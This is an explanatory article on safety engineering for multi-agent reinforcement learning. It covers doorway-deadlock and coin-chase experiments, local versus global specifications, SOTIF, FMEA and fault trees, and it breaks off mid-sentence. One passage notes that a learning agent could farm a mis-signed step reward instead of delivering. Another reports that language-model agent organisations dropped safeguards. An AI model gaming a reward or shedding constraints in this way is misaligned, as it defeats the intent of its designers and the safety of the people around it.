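# System safety engineering for multi-agent reinforcement learning

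## Learning agents and the basic terms of system safety

System safety engineering is the practice of looking for ways a whole system could cause a serious loss, and changing its design or operation before the loss happens. Multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL) is a way of producing controllers for machines that work side by side. Several software agents act in one environment, and a training algorithm adjusts each agent according to the rewards its actions earn. Both subjects are relevant wherever learning machines share a road, an airspace or a factory floor, because machines in a group can block or hit one another in ways that testing each machine alone would not reveal.

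A small example contains most of the difficulty of making multi-agent systems safe. *Emergence in Multi-Agent Systems* (Altmann, Schönberger and colleagues, 2024) simulates two robots on a grid, a setup motivated by smart factories and large warehouses. The robots start in adjoining rooms joined by a single doorway, and each has to reach a target in the other's room. Both robots took the shortest path, reached the doorway at the same moment and stayed there until the program ended the run after 30 steps.

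### Agents, policies and rewards

An agent is a component that observes part of its environment and chooses actions. Here each robot's controller is an agent, and its actions are single moves up, down, left or right. The agent's policy is the rule that turns observations into actions. In reinforcement learning, a designer writes a reward, which is a number the agent receives after each step, instead of writing the policy by hand. Over many attempts, the training algorithm shifts the policy towards actions that lead to more reward. Altmann and colleagues set the reward at −1 for every step and +50 for reaching the target, so that short routes score best.

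Training aims at the discounted return, the sum of all future rewards with later ones counting for less:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 1, a robot that reaches its target on the tenth step collects 50 − 10 = 40, and a robot stuck for 30 steps collects −30. With γ = 0.9, the returns for the same two runs are about 12.9 and −9.6. The choice of γ is therefore a design decision that affects safety, because a low value gives distant effects, such as a queue building up behind a stationary robot, almost no weight in what the algorithm optimises.

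Each robot observes only four numbers, its own coordinates and those of its target, so it has no information about the other robot. This is partial observation. Amato (2024), in *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution*, notes that agents with partial observation usually benefit from remembering what they have observed and done, and that a policy that uses only the latest observation can be arbitrarily worse than one that uses the history. The doorway robots' policies have no memory, and at run time each robot takes its policy's most probable move. This explains the deadlock, because a blocked robot receives the same four numbers at every step and so makes the same move.

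### The Markov game

The usual mathematical model for such a situation is the Markov game. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and on what the agents do now, not on how they got there. Altmann and colleagues use these components:

| Component | Symbol | At the doorway |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | $\mathcal{D}$ | the two robots |
| States | $\mathcal{S}$ | every arrangement of robots, targets, walls and free squares |
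| Observations | $\mathcal{Z}$, with a function $\Omega$ that derives them from the state | own position and the position of the target |
| Joint actions | $\mathcal{J}$ | pairs of moves, 4 × 4 = 16 in all |
| Transitions | $\mathcal{T}$ | where both robots stand after each pair of moves |
| Rewards | $\mathcal{R}$ | −1 per step and +50 at the target, for each robot separately |

A safety engineer has to judge the joint policy, which consists of the policies of all the agents. In the doorway game each robot earns its own reward, so it gains nothing from the other's arrival. Amato describes the fully cooperative variant, the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process (Dec-POMDP), where the whole team receives one shared reward, so a blocked door lowers everyone's score.

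These models grow quickly. Ten robots with four possible moves each have over a million joint actions. Policies with memory are far more numerous. By Amato's count, an agent with $|A|$ actions and $|O|$ possible observations has $|A|^{|O|^{H}}$ deterministic policies over $H$ steps. One robot with four moves and two possible observations therefore has $4^{1024}$ policies over ten steps, a number with 617 digits. Nobody can check every joint policy or, in general, prove that training has found the best one.

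### Training apart, training together

Altmann and colleagues trained the two robots independently and brought them together only for the evaluation. Strictly speaking, this is single-agent learning followed by shared use. The arrangement is realistic, since a warehouse might buy robots from different vendors, but the resulting deadlock does not by itself show what happens when robots learn in each other's presence.

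When agents do learn in one environment, a new problem appears. For robot 1, robot 2 is simply part of the surroundings. The chance that robot 1 ends up in a new state $s'$ after its own move $a_1$ is

$$P_1(s' \mid s, a_1) = \sum_{a_2} \pi_2(a_2 \mid o_2)\, \mathcal{T}(s' \mid s, a_1, a_2),$$

where $\pi_2$ is the policy of robot 2 and $o_2$ is what robot 2 observes in state $s$. The building, and with it $\mathcal{T}$, stays the same throughout. But every time training changes $\pi_2$, it changes $P_1$ as well. Suppose robot 1 has settled on a route through the doorway because the doorway was nearly always free. If robot 2 then starts to favour the same route, robot 1's estimates are out of date although nothing about robot 1 has changed. For an assessor it follows that test results for one robot hold only for the partner policies present in the test.

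Amato sorts training methods into three types. In decentralised training, each agent learns on its own with any single-agent algorithm and no central phase. In fully centralised control, one policy receives all the observations and chooses all the actions, but this approach suffers from the exponential growth described above and needs reliable communication while the robots work. Most MARL work lies between the two and uses centralised training for decentralised execution, which both *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) and *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Intelligent Transportation Systems* (2025) describe as the dominant approach. A common form adds a critic, a second learned function that scores actions during training. The critic may use the true state and all agents' actions, $Q_i(s, a_1, \dots, a_N)$, while each policy uses only its own agent's observation. After training, the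 engineers discard the critic and each agent acts on its own.

At the doorway, a central critic could give "left robot moves forward" a low score only when the right robot is also moving forward. The left robot could then learn a fixed habit, such as always taking a longer route, but it could not learn to react to the right robot's position if its observations and memory do not include that position. Central training normally takes place in a simulator, as *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes, so a mistake in the simulator can affect every policy. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Intelligent Transportation Systems* warns that the central infrastructure may be infeasible where privacy matters, which would presumably include competing vendors who do not want to show each other their policies.

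### Loss, hazard and risk

System safety begins with losses, which are outcomes that stakeholders will not accept. Analysts can define losses broadly or narrowly. *Introduction to System Safety* (2013), from NASA's ASK Magazine, includes destroyed property, a lost mission and environmental damage along with death and injury. *Safer Complex Systems* (McDermid, Burton and colleagues, 2021) excludes purely economic losses from safety unless they affect human health. The broad definition suits groups of robots better because the same blocked door can cause both late orders and a worker's injury.

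A hazard is a system state that, in a worst-case environment, leads to a loss. Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026), in *RL-STPA*, give three tests for a hazard, taken from System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method that works down from losses. A hazard must be a state of the system, not a cause inside one component or a condition of the surroundings. It must lead to a loss in some worst case. It must also be a state to prevent, not one the system has to pass through in normal work. "Robot 2 cannot detect robot 1" fails because it names a cause inside a component. "A robot is in the doorway" fails because each robot has to go through the doorway. "Both robots are at the doorway and neither can leave" passes all three tests. This state delays deliveries on an ordinary day and obstructs an exit during a fire.

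A safety constraint turns the hazard into a requirement. For a learning delivery drone, Senczyszyn and colleagues required a separation of at least 0.25 metres from obstacles. They also required that if the drone came closer, something had to detect this and prevent a collision. Similarly, the robots must not block the doorway for more than, for example, ten seconds, and if they do, someone or something must detect the blockage and clear it. Neither robot can guarantee this alone, so the constraint applies to the two robots together.

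Risk combines the likelihood of harm with its severity. McDermid and colleagues define safety as freedom from unacceptable risk, because no system is realistically free of all risk. They cite the target for civil aircraft of no more than one catastrophic event per billion flying hours. A comparable figure for the doorway would require estimating how often the robots arrive together. That frequency depends on both policies and on the flow of orders, so it does not appear in the data sheet for any single robot.

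### From fault to failure, and why reliability is not enough

Engineers describe how a loss happens as a chain of fault, error and failure. A fault is a flaw in a part or in the design. An error is the resulting discrepancy between a value or condition and what it ought to be. A failure occurs when the system no longer does what it is meant to do. An error does not always lead to a failure. Czarnecki and Kuwajima (2023), in *STEAM & MoSAFE*, give the example of an object detector that misses a vehicle ahead in a single camera frame. The car can compensate by braking harder a moment later, but it will hit the vehicle if the detector keeps missing it. Similarly, a robot that loses one step at the doorway loses only one point, but it fails the whole task if it loses thirty steps.

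Altmann and colleagues apply the chain to groups of agents. They describe the fault as a mismatch between what the designer intends for the whole system and what each agent's reward and observations capture. The error is the resulting departure from the intended behaviour, and the failure is what people eventually see, in this case two motionless robots with no defective parts.

This is why reliability and safety are different properties. Reliability is the probability that a part does what its specification requires for a given period. More reliable motors would only make the two robots reach the doorway together more consistently. A robot whose battery often dies while it sits in its charging bay is unreliable but harms nobody. Nancy Leveson, who developed STPA, wrote in *Engineering a Safer World* that high reliability is "neither necessary nor sufficient for safety". In *Is There a Direct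 Correlation Between Reliability & Safety?*, a reliability engineer with more than thirty years in the field quotes this passage and accepts that the link is not direct, but insists from experience that reliable operations tend to be safer. Both can be right, because better parts prevent losses where most losses come from worn or broken parts, but may do very little where losses come from interaction.

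*Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) describes robotaxis in San Francisco that met a situation they could not handle, stopped to avoid a crash, and got in the way of emergency crews. This can happen without any part failing, and stopping is a safety measure for the individual vehicle. City responders reported at least 55 cases of interference of various kinds, and the fire department later put the number at 74. Nobody definitively traced an injury to any of these cases, so they are evidence of added risk rather than of harm.

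McDermid and colleagues call a failure of this type systemic because it originates in the interactions between parts or with the environment. They give the example of the Boeing 737 MAX accidents, where the unsafe behaviour arose from the aircraft and its pilots together. They do not count a tyre that bursts on landing because a badly made brake has seized. A broken part can set off a systemic failure, but it does not explain the failure.

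### Safety of the intended functionality

Car makers faced the same problem once their vehicles began to depend on cameras, radar and machine learning. The older standard for electronic systems in cars, ISO 26262, covers malfunctions, on the assumption that the intended function is safe. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), better known as ISO 21448 or SOTIF, covers hazards that can arise without a malfunction. It applies only to series-production road vehicles, so its use for warehouse robots is an analogy. ISO has marked the current edition for revision.

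ISO (2022) defines the safety of the intended functionality as the absence of unreasonable risk due to hazards that result from "functional insufficiencies", of which there are two kinds. An insufficiency of specification is a gap or mistake in what the system is specified to do. ISO's examples are a cruise control with an incomplete rule for its distance to the car in front, and a system that cannot handle an uncommon road sign because the specification omitted it. A performance insufficiency is a technical limit, such as the short range of a sensor or too little computing power. Either kind can have no effect until a triggering condition, a specific circumstance of the scenario, activates it.

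In the doorway example, the insufficiency is that neither the reward nor the observation accounts for the other robot. The triggering condition is simultaneous arrival, which Altmann and colleagues arranged by placing both robots at the same distance from the door. The hazardous behaviour is the blockage, and whether harm follows depends on the rest of the scenario, including whether a worker is near enough to drag one robot aside. ISO's term "multiple-point" insufficiency fits the pair fairly well. It describes an insufficiency that leads to hazardous behaviour only together with insufficiencies in other elements. If one of the two robots could detect the other and give way, its partner's insufficiency would not cause a blockage here. However, ISO wrote the term for elements inside one vehicle, whose manufacturer can inspect all of them.

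Insufficient specification matters most when an agent learns its behaviour from a reward. A programmer given incomplete instructions can usually infer what the client wants and fill the gaps (few would write a warehouse controller that ignores other robots). A training algorithm uses only the reward, which, in the words of Senczyszyn and colleagues, "implicitly defines all objectives, including safety". Anything the designer leaves out has no effect on training unless it happens to affect the reward. The designer also cannot specify everything. As Altmann and colleagues observe, anyone who could specify the ideal behaviour completely could use that specification as the program and would not need learning.

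Better training does not fix the deadlock, because poor learning cannot be its cause. Altmann and colleagues also tested the doorway with planning agents, which calculate a route from a map and learn nothing, and these agents blocked each other in the same way. In the same experiments, training at the doorway converged for only six of ten random starting points, but that is a separate performance problem with its own remedy.

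Insufficient specification and insufficient performance are not always easy to tell apart. A robot stuck at the door performs badly by its own reward, losing 1 per step, and an engineer could reasonably call its inability to see the other robot a sensor limitation. Altmann and colleagues concede that an insufficient specification may show up as insufficient performance. The label matters because it affects how a team tries to fix the problem. A team that treats the deadlock as weak performance will train the robots for longer, and both will keep taking the shortest path to the same square.

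Learning agents need guidance on finding insufficiencies of performance and specification, but little exists. According to *Risk Management Core* (2023), ISO 21448 offers general guidelines for finding performance insufficiencies but refers to no method for finding insufficiencies of specification. Czarnecki and Kuwajima find no concrete method for deriving either kind from a system's architecture.

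### The order of work

An engineer who has to make the two robots safe can proceed in seven steps. The engineer first specifies the pair's intended behaviour in checkable terms, namely that both robots reach their targets and that the doorway is never blocked for more than ten seconds. The next step is to list the hazards and how they could arise, working on paper up from the agents and down from the losses. The engineer then searches in simulation for joint behaviour that the analysis missed. If a run is hazardous, the engineer traces it to a local design choice, such as a reward or an observation, then corrects that choice and retrains the agents. The engineer then has to argue, in a safety case backed by evidence, that the remaining risk is acceptable. Monitoring continues for as long as the robots are in use.

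The clauses of ISO 21448 follow a similar order: specification, hazard identification, functional changes, testing of known and unknown scenarios, a decision on release, and monitoring in the field. According to Czarnecki and Kuwajima, a team that finds the risk too high at any stage modifies the system and repeats the process. When the robots are learning agents, retraining one changes the other's environment, so the engineer must analyze both again after correcting either one.

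## How correct local specifications produce a wrong global outcome

Each doorway robot receives a penalty for every step and a bonus at the target, which produces a short, successful trip when the other robot is absent. Altmann and colleagues built a general model of how sensible individual instructions like these can make the group fail, and they tested repairs in two small simulated worlds. They are concerned with what they call "AI Fusion", where AI components that nobody designed or trained to work together meet in the field.

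### Two approximations

The model starts from a global specification, written $\mathcal{F}^*$, which states what the designer intends the whole system to do. A specification is true (⊤) if everything the system does is acceptable and false (⊥) otherwise. It can allow a wide range of behaviour and need not prescribe a sequence of moves. In the doorway example, $\mathcal{F}^*$ requires the robots to reach their targets in as few steps as possible.

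Altmann and colleagues give two reasons why engineers cannot derive each agent's policy directly from $\mathcal{F}^*$. Engineers can simulate what a set of joint actions leads to, but they usually cannot work backwards from a desired joint result to the right action for each agent. The agents may also lack the information on which $\mathcal{F}^*$ depends. The designer therefore writes a local specification $\hat{\mathcal{F}}_i$ for each agent $i$, in practice by choosing its observations, actions and rewards. Together the local specifications form a substitute for the global one:

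$$\hat{\mathcal{F}} = \hat{\mathcal{F}}_1(\mathcal{M} \mid \pi_1) \wedge \dots \wedge \hat{\mathcal{F}}_N(\mathcal{M} \mid \pi_N)$$

The symbol ∧ means "and", $\mathcal{M}$ is the Markov game and $\pi_i$ is the policy of agent $i$. Splitting $\mathcal{F}^*$ into these pieces is the first approximation, because the pieces may not capture everything in the original. Training is the second, because it is meant to produce a policy for which $\hat{\mathcal{F}}_i$ is always true, but commonly produces one for which $\hat{\mathcal{F}}_i$ is true most of the time or under certain conditions.

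More training improves only one of these approximations. Suppose ten robots each meet their local specification in 99% of runs, independently of one another. All ten then meet their specifications in $0.99^{10}$, or about 90%, of runs, and better training can raise that figure towards 100%. Training does not change the gap between $\hat{\mathcal{F}}$ and $\mathcal{F}^*$, because it does not use $\mathcal{F}^*$.

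Altmann and colleagues use the word emergence only for behaviour in this gap, where the system fulfils $\hat{\mathcal{F}}$ but no longer fulfils $\mathcal{F}^*$. A difference between the two specifications makes such behaviour possible but not certain. The doorway robots' rewards leave out the other robot on every trip, and on most trips this would do no harm. The harm occurs when two of what Altmann and colleagues call "blind spots" overlap. A robot that ignores others can share a door with one that gives way, but not with another that ignores others and arrives at the same moment.

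The fault is the mismatch $\hat{\mathcal{F}} \neq \mathcal{F}^*$, the error is a run that departs from $\mathcal{F}^*$, and the failure is the deadlock. The fault exists once the designer has chosen the rewards and observations, so an analyst can look for it before anyone trains a policy. Altmann and colleagues add a step to the usual development cycle. After engineers check each policy against its local specification, they run all the policies together, look for emergent effects, and adjust $\mathcal{M}$ if they find any.

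The four combinations of local and global success look like this at the doorway, if $\mathcal{F}^*$ requires only that both robots arrive:

| | Both robots arrive | At least one robot never arrives |
|---|---|---|
| **Each robot, tested alone, takes a shortest route** | The robots start at different distances from the door and pass through in turn | The robots start at equal distances and block the door |
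| **At least one robot, tested alone, does not** | One robot makes a detour, which lets the other through | A badly trained robot wanders around its own room until time runs out |

In the model, emergence is the top right cell. Testing single robots can distinguish the rows, but distinguishing the columns takes a joint run or an analysis of the pair. In solo tests, the robot whose detour makes the pair work (bottom left cell) would score worse, which is a problem for anyone who buys robots based on such tests. The detour also complicates the notation $\mathcal{F}^* \vdash \hat{\mathcal{F}}$, which Altmann and colleagues use to connect the global and local specifications. The sign ⊢ normally means that the right side follows from the left, but the detour meets the global specification while breaking a local one, so $\hat{\mathcal{F}}$ does not strictly follow from $\mathcal{F}^*$. The sign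 makes sense only as a record that the designer derived the local specifications from the global one.

### One robot chases another

In the first of the two simulated worlds, two robots have to collect the coins on a grid in as few steps as possible. In the main example, five coins lie along a quarter circle from the top left corner to the bottom right. The left robot starts in the bottom left corner, eight steps from the coin at either end of the arc. The right robot starts on the same row, four steps from the bottom right coin. Each step gives a reward of -1 and each coin a reward of 50.

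Altmann and colleagues gave the task to planning agents and learning agents. The planning agents treat it as a travelling-salesperson problem. They turn the grid into a network with a weight on each move, then build a low-weight tour through the coins greedily, taking the best next stop each time without searching for the best overall tour. The learning agents use advantage actor-critic (A2C), which trains one neural network to choose actions and another to estimate future reward. Each learning agent observes its own position and that of the nearest coin. Neither kind of agent takes the other robot into account.

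The coins at the two ends of the arc are equally attractive to the left robot. If it heads right, the right robot reaches the bottom right coin first, after four steps. The left robot's nearest remaining coin is then the next one along the arc, but this is also the right robot's next coin, and the right robot is closer. The left robot trails behind for the rest of the run, and the right robot collects all five coins in 20 steps.

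The total reward barely reflects the problem. The right robot earns 5 × 50 − 20 = 230 and the left robot earns −20, for a total of 210. If the left robot took the top two coins and the right robot took the other three, the distances in this layout imply that they would finish in 12 steps and earn a total of 226. They would take 40% less time but earn less than 8% more, so an engineer who monitored only the total reward could easily miss the chase.

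For the planning agents, Altmann and colleagues replaced the uniform cost of a step with one that depends on the row $y$:

$$\mathcal{P}_{x,y} = (-0.55 - 0.05y,\; 50)$$

The first entry is the reward for a step and the second is the bonus for a coin. The rows have to count from the top, since the purpose is to lower the penalty for steps in the upper part of the grid. A step in row 1 then earns −0.55 − 0.05 = −0.60, and a step in row 9, at the bottom, earns −0.55 − 0.45 = −1.00. The left robot's total penalty is 8.00 for eight steps along the bottom row and 6.20 for eight steps up the left edge, if each step takes the penalty of the row it enters. This breaks the tie, and the left robot goes up. The right robot's first move does not change, because the bottom right coin still has the lowest penalty to reach, at 4.00.

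Altmann and colleagues suggest that the same gradient would arguably settle other ties. It would not settle the tie for a robot midway between two coins on its own row, which would still incur the same penalty in either direction.

The learning agents received a different remedy. Altmann and colleagues left the reward alone and changed the rule that determines which coin counts as nearest:

$$\lVert t - i \rVert = \begin{cases} |\mathbb{P}_i(t)| + |\mathbb{P}_i(j)| & \text{if another agent } j \text{ is on the path} \\ |\mathbb{P}_i(t)| & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

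Here $|\mathbb{P}_i(t)|$ is the length of agent $i$'s path to target $t$, and $|\mathbb{P}_i(j)|$ is the length of its path to the other agent. The right robot stands four steps along the left robot's path to the bottom right coin, so that coin now counts as 8 + 4 = 12 steps away. The top left coin still counts as 8, so the left robot chooses it.

In the example, both remedies divided the work as intended, with two coins for the left robot and three for the right. Altmann and colleagues then generated 20 further layouts, each with 2 to 12 coins placed randomly on the quarter circle. Both kinds of agent showed the emergent behaviour in 15 of the 20, which suggests that the chase does not depend on the exact tie in the first example. With the remedies, the agents needed at least four fewer steps on average. The planning agents were faster than the learning agents with or without the remedies.

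The learned policies in this comparison came from ten training runs on the five-coin layout, each with a different random seed. Altmann and colleagues excluded one run that did not converge properly. They also note that the path-aware rule could fail when two robots approach the same coin along paths that cross only just before it. Neither robot is on the other's path until the last moment, so the rule adds its penalty too late to change the decision.

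### Two robots at one door

The chase wastes one robot's time, but the coins still get collected. At the doorway, the whole task fails, and each robot ends the run with −30 instead of 50 minus its number of steps.

For the learning agents, Altmann and colleagues added an auxiliary target, a tile in the corner at position (1, 1), that applies when both robots have equally far to go. The left robot visits the tile before heading for the door, which adds two steps to its trip but keeps the robots from meeting at the bottleneck. The last robot arrived after 13 steps on average, so the left robot scores 37. With no detour and a clear path, it would have needed 11 steps and scored 39. Giving way therefore lowers the left robot's score by 2 points and saves each robot from a score of −30. An engineer cannot just add the tile to a finished policy, because the training has to include trips to it.

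The row gradient that cured the chase was not enough for the planning agents at the door. Altmann and colleagues distorted the cost of a step along both axes instead:

$$r_{\text{step}}(x, y) = -1 + \frac{5}{y}\sqrt[3]{\frac{x - 4}{4}}$$

Here $r_{\text{step}}$ is the reward for one step, and the bonus at the target stays at 50. At $x = 4$ the root is zero and the penalty for a step is the usual 1. At $x = 1$, $y = 1$ the penalty is about 5.54. The factor $5/y$ weakens the distortion as $y$ grows. Because of the distortion, the route with the lowest total penalty is no longer the one with the fewest steps, and the two robots' lowest-penalty routes differ in length. One of these routes leads around the centre of the right room, which gives the left robot time to get through the door. The planning agents finished after 16.8 steps on average, with a 95% confidence interval of about 16.06 to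 17.54. They were slower than the learning agents because the distorted penalties lengthened both robots' routes, whereas the tile delayed only one robot.

As printed, the formula makes the root positive where $x$ is greater than 4, and a step at $x = 5$, $y = 1$ has a reward of about +2.15. A planning agent whose trip ends at the target may never benefit from this, but a learning agent trained on the same formula could collect more reward by moving back and forth between such squares than by making its delivery. Altmann and colleagues used the formula only for planning agents, but the example illustrates how a reward change that corrects one deviation can make another possible.

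### What the remedies depend on

Altmann and colleagues designed the doorway remedies after watching the robots block the door and working out why. They fitted the costs and the position of the tile by hand to that grid, then tested the remedies on the same layout. The coin remedies have better support because the 20 random test layouts differ from the one that prompted the remedies, although the coins always lie on the same arc. The experiments therefore show that a local change can repair a known deviation, but they give little reason to expect that the same tile would help in a building with two doors. Altmann and colleagues mention several more general methods of correcting a reward but don't compare their own remedies against them.

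Getting the robots the information they need is a more serious difficulty. The path-aware rule needs the other robot's position, and the rule for the tile requires comparing the two robots' distances, even though Altmann and colleagues justify local remedies on the ground that agents often have no access to global information. According to the notes to their published code, both mechanisms are mainly in utility functions, separate from the trained models' stored parameters. In effect, a dispatcher gives each robot its next target. Robots from two vendors could use such a dispatcher only if both vendors agreed to report positions to it and accept targets from it. The cost maps for the planning agents need no exchange of information while the robots work, because the designer has already built knowledge of the other robot into them. That makes the maps easier to deploy but also more fragile,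 since their values are right only for the starting positions and floor plan the designer had in mind.

The robots trained alone, so the experiments also don't show what joint training would have done. Each time the left robot met the right robot at the door during training, it would have lost about 67 points compared with taking the detour, a strong incentive to learn some way to avoid the deadlock. Joint training might therefore have removed the deadlock without any tile. It might also have disrupted a working remedy, because the right robot's policy would have kept changing after the left robot learned to give way.

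The 13-step average covers only the six in ten seeds whose training converged, so a buyer who trains a single pair of robots needs to test for failed training before release.

### Testing the definitions

Before they introduce local specifications, Altmann and colleagues define an emergent property in another way. They apply a single specification $\mathcal{F}$ to the joint policy $\boldsymbol{\pi}$ and to each separate policy, and call the property emergent if the answers disagree:

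$$\mathcal{F}(\boldsymbol{\pi}) \neq \mathcal{F}(\pi_1) \wedge \dots \wedge \mathcal{F}(\pi_N)$$

This definition compares the whole with its parts, while the later one compares what the designer wrote ($\hat{\mathcal{F}}$) with what the designer meant ($\mathcal{F}^*$). The two definitions can classify the same run differently. Let $\mathcal{F}$ be "all five coins within 12 steps". Alone, the right robot needs at least 20 steps and the left robot at least 24, so the right-hand side is false. Together they finish in 12 by dividing the work well, so the left-hand side is true. This teamwork is emergent under the first definition but not under the later one, because the outcome is what the designer intended. A safety engineer needs the later definition, since a hazard analysis that flagged every useful act of cooperation would be unmanageable.

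The later definition has its own weakness because the formula for $\hat{\mathcal{F}}$ makes each local specification depend on only one agent's policy. At the doorway, both robots meet their local specifications only when tested separately. In the joint run, each earns −30 and fails at its own errand. In the chase, the leading robot does very well by its own reward and the trailing robot does badly. Neither experiment contains a run in which every agent succeeds by its own measure while the group fails.

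Such a run would occur if both robots reached their targets in good time, but the left robot's detour crossed a walkway where people were working. Both robots would collect their bonus, and neither reward function accounts for people. An engineer has to look for the two kinds of deviation differently. A monitor that compares each robot's return in service with its return in solo tests would quickly detect the deadlock, because the return would have fallen from 39 to −30. It would miss the walkway crossing because the returns would look normal.

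Altmann and colleagues also assume that $\mathcal{F}^*$ is known and correct. They acknowledge that what people write down already only approximates what they want, but leave that problem to other fields. Their own global specification, "as few steps as possible", contains no number, so it cannot settle whether the remedies succeeded. With a limit of 15 steps, the learning agents would pass with their average of 13, and the planning agents would fail with theirs of 16.8. The specification also omits the ten-second limit on a blocked door, which a safety engineer would probably care about more. In practice, part of the work is to turn $\mathcal{F}^*$ into measurable requirements, and some deviations will turn out to be faults in $\mathcal{F}^*$ itself. Altmann and colleagues concede that $\mathcal{F}^*$ may not be known or correct outside their examples, and they suggest using human feedback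 to fill in incomplete specifications.

### What kind of emergence this is

The word "emergence" covers very different things, and some of them would be beyond the reach of hazard analysis. Fromm, in *Types and Forms of Emergence*, sorts them by the feedback involved:

| Type | Feedback | Can it be predicted? | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| I. Simple or nominal | None from the whole back to its parts | Yes | The function of a clock, the pressure of a gas |
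| II. Weak | From the whole back to its parts, either damping or amplifying | In principle, though not in every detail | Ants foraging, a bubble in a stock market |
| III. Multiple | Several loops, with learning and adaptation | No, or only as chaos | Real stock markets, ecosystems after a catastrophe |
| IV. Strong | All of these, including feedback between different systems | Not even in principle | The emergence of life or of culture |

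Altmann and colleagues' experiments fit type III poorly, although they place their work there because of its many feedbacks and its unpredictability. The policies are fixed by the time the robots meet, so neither robot learns or adapts during the joint run. Anyone with the floor plan can predict the deadlock without a simulation by counting the squares from each robot to the door and finding that the numbers are equal. The robots obstruct each other, but Fromm allows for such feedback between equals within type I. The chase is closer to type II, since the right robot removes a coin and this change in the environment redirects the left robot. Type III would better fit robots that keep learning side by side, each adapting to the other's latest behavior.

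If the deadlock is predictable, engineers can find it by analysis. For type III behaviour, they would have to rely much more on simulation and on monitoring in service. Altmann and colleagues quote a dictionary definition by which emergent properties are neither predictable from the parts nor reducible to them. Taken literally, this definition would defeat their purpose, because nobody could trace an irreducible property back to a reward or an observation. Their model uses a weaker definition, in which emergent behaviour is whatever the whole system does that tests of single agents do not reveal.

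*Classifying Emergence in Robot Swarms* (2025) finds no consensus among researchers on how to define these terms, and treats Fromm's type III partly as acknowledging that real systems often show several kinds of emergence at once. A warehouse could easily combine a predictable deadlock at one door with unpredictable shifts in traffic as the robots retrain. A type of emergence is therefore more useful as a label for a particular deviation than for a whole system.

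### Later work on safe parts and unsafe wholes

Work published in 2026 supports the model's central claim, although most of it concerns agents built on language models rather than robots trained with reinforcement learning. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) cites Altmann and colleagues for describing misalignment between agents in safety engineering terms, but it does not test their model. Other papers reach similar conclusions in different ways.

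Two papers prove that individually safe agents can form an unsafe system. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) considers agents with sets of capabilities, where some capabilities become available only when others are present together. For example, one robot might be able to unlock a gate and another to carry solvent, in a building where solvent must never reach the next hall. The two robots together can break this rule, though neither can alone. The proof needs only three capabilities and one such "and" condition. An analyst who links capabilities only in pairs cannot represent the danger, because no single link leads to the forbidden result. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) constructs two agents that are each safe on every possible input but form an unsafe system once they are connected and can send each other messages.

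*Safety is Non-Compositional* adds that better component design cannot patch this problem. Its proof shows that passing every component test does not guarantee that the system is safe, however good the components are. A local correction can still work, as it did at the doorway, where a change to one robot's targets cured the deadlock. But the evidence that it has worked must come from the whole system, and Altmann and colleagues obtained it by running the robots together after each change.

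Altmann and colleagues assume that splitting a global goal into local ones loses information, and this loss also appears in an experiment. *AI Organizations are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (2026) compares single language-model agents with organisations in which a manager agent divides the task among others. On one task, building a news recommendation system, the single agents combined a language model with hard-coded safeguards in 30 of 50 runs, while the organisations relied on a language model in 37 of 50, almost always without explicit safeguards. The transcripts suggest that this happened because each sub-agent worked on a narrow part of the problem, and constraints that the manager had not written into the sub-task tended to disappear. This is close to a direct observation of $\hat{\mathcal{F}}$ falling short of $\mathcal{F}^*$, except that a machine did the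 splitting. The organisations were also more effective at their tasks, so a check on performance alone would have favoured them.

*Global Coherence* (2026) examines what happens when a single agent lacks information, and claims to give the first exact condition for failures where every agent is right and the team is still wrong. Its central theorem concerns aliasing, where situations that require different things look the same to the agent. The blocked robot is an example, because its four numbers are the same whether the doorway is free or occupied. In the experiments, running the models in different ways did not remove the predicted failures, but making an agent responsible for the missing piece of state did. This agrees with the doorway results, where the remedy for the learning agents added a comparison with the other robot. *Global Coherence* also proves that choosing the smallest sufficient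 set of information is computationally hard. The missing item is obvious for two robots and one door, but with fifty robots an engineer cannot expect to find the smallest sufficient set of observations by trying every combination.

*Worse Together* (2026) studies a setting similar to the one with several vendors, in which each human user on a team brings a separate agent. This arrangement can itself create coordination problems, and the agents may represent people with competing goals. Appointing a team lead is one solution, but systems that arise without central planning do not always have anyone to fill that role. The tile and the path-aware rule have the same limitation, since both depend on someone who knows where all the robots are and whose instructions every robot follows.

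## Working up from the agents with FMEA, fault trees and HAZOP

Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), fault tree analysis, and the hazard and operability study (HAZOP) are three common, long-established methods for finding hazards. All three describe a system through its parts and the links between them, so they are an obvious first choice for a group of agents. They also assume that analysts know the parts and how each can fail, and that causes occur independently of one another. A group of learning agents may not satisfy these assumptions.

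### FMEA: one part at a time

In an FMEA, the analyst lists each part of the system, its function, and the ways it could fail to perform that function, which are its failure modes. For each failure mode, the analyst records the effect on neighbouring parts and on the whole system. Many teams then score each failure mode from 1 to 10 for severity, frequency and how hard it is to detect, and multiply the three scores. Suppose a drive motor stops now and then (frequency 4), can leave a robot blocking an exit (severity 8), and sets off an alarm when it stops (detection 2). Its score is 4 × 8 × 2 = 64. The team starts with the highest scores and repeats the analysis after each design change.

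An FMEA of the two doorway robots would produce several useful rows. A motor can stop, a battery can run flat, or the control program can crash, and any of these blocks the door if it happens while the robot is in the doorway. A position sensor can report the wrong square, so the policy chooses a move for the wrong place. None of these rows describes the deadlock, because it happens without any part failing.

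The analyst could add the row "policy does not give way", but only after understanding the problem by other means, because a failure mode is a departure from a part's function and neither robot's local specification includes giving way. Even then the row might look harmless, because FMEA usually considers one failure at a time and assumes everything else works as intended. Under that assumption, robot 2 gives way when robot 1 does not, and both get through.

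### Fault trees: from an unwanted event to its causes

A fault tree works in the opposite direction from an FMEA, although its lowest level often contains the same part failures. *System of Systems Hazard Analysis Using HAZOP and FTA* (Ul Muram, Javed and Punnekkat) describes the procedure. The team picks an unwanted top event and asks what could directly cause it. An OR gate joins causes that are each sufficient, and an AND gate joins causes that must occur together. The team then asks the same question about each cause until it reaches basic events that need no further breakdown.

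For the top event "the doorway is blocked for more than ten seconds", a small tree could be written as

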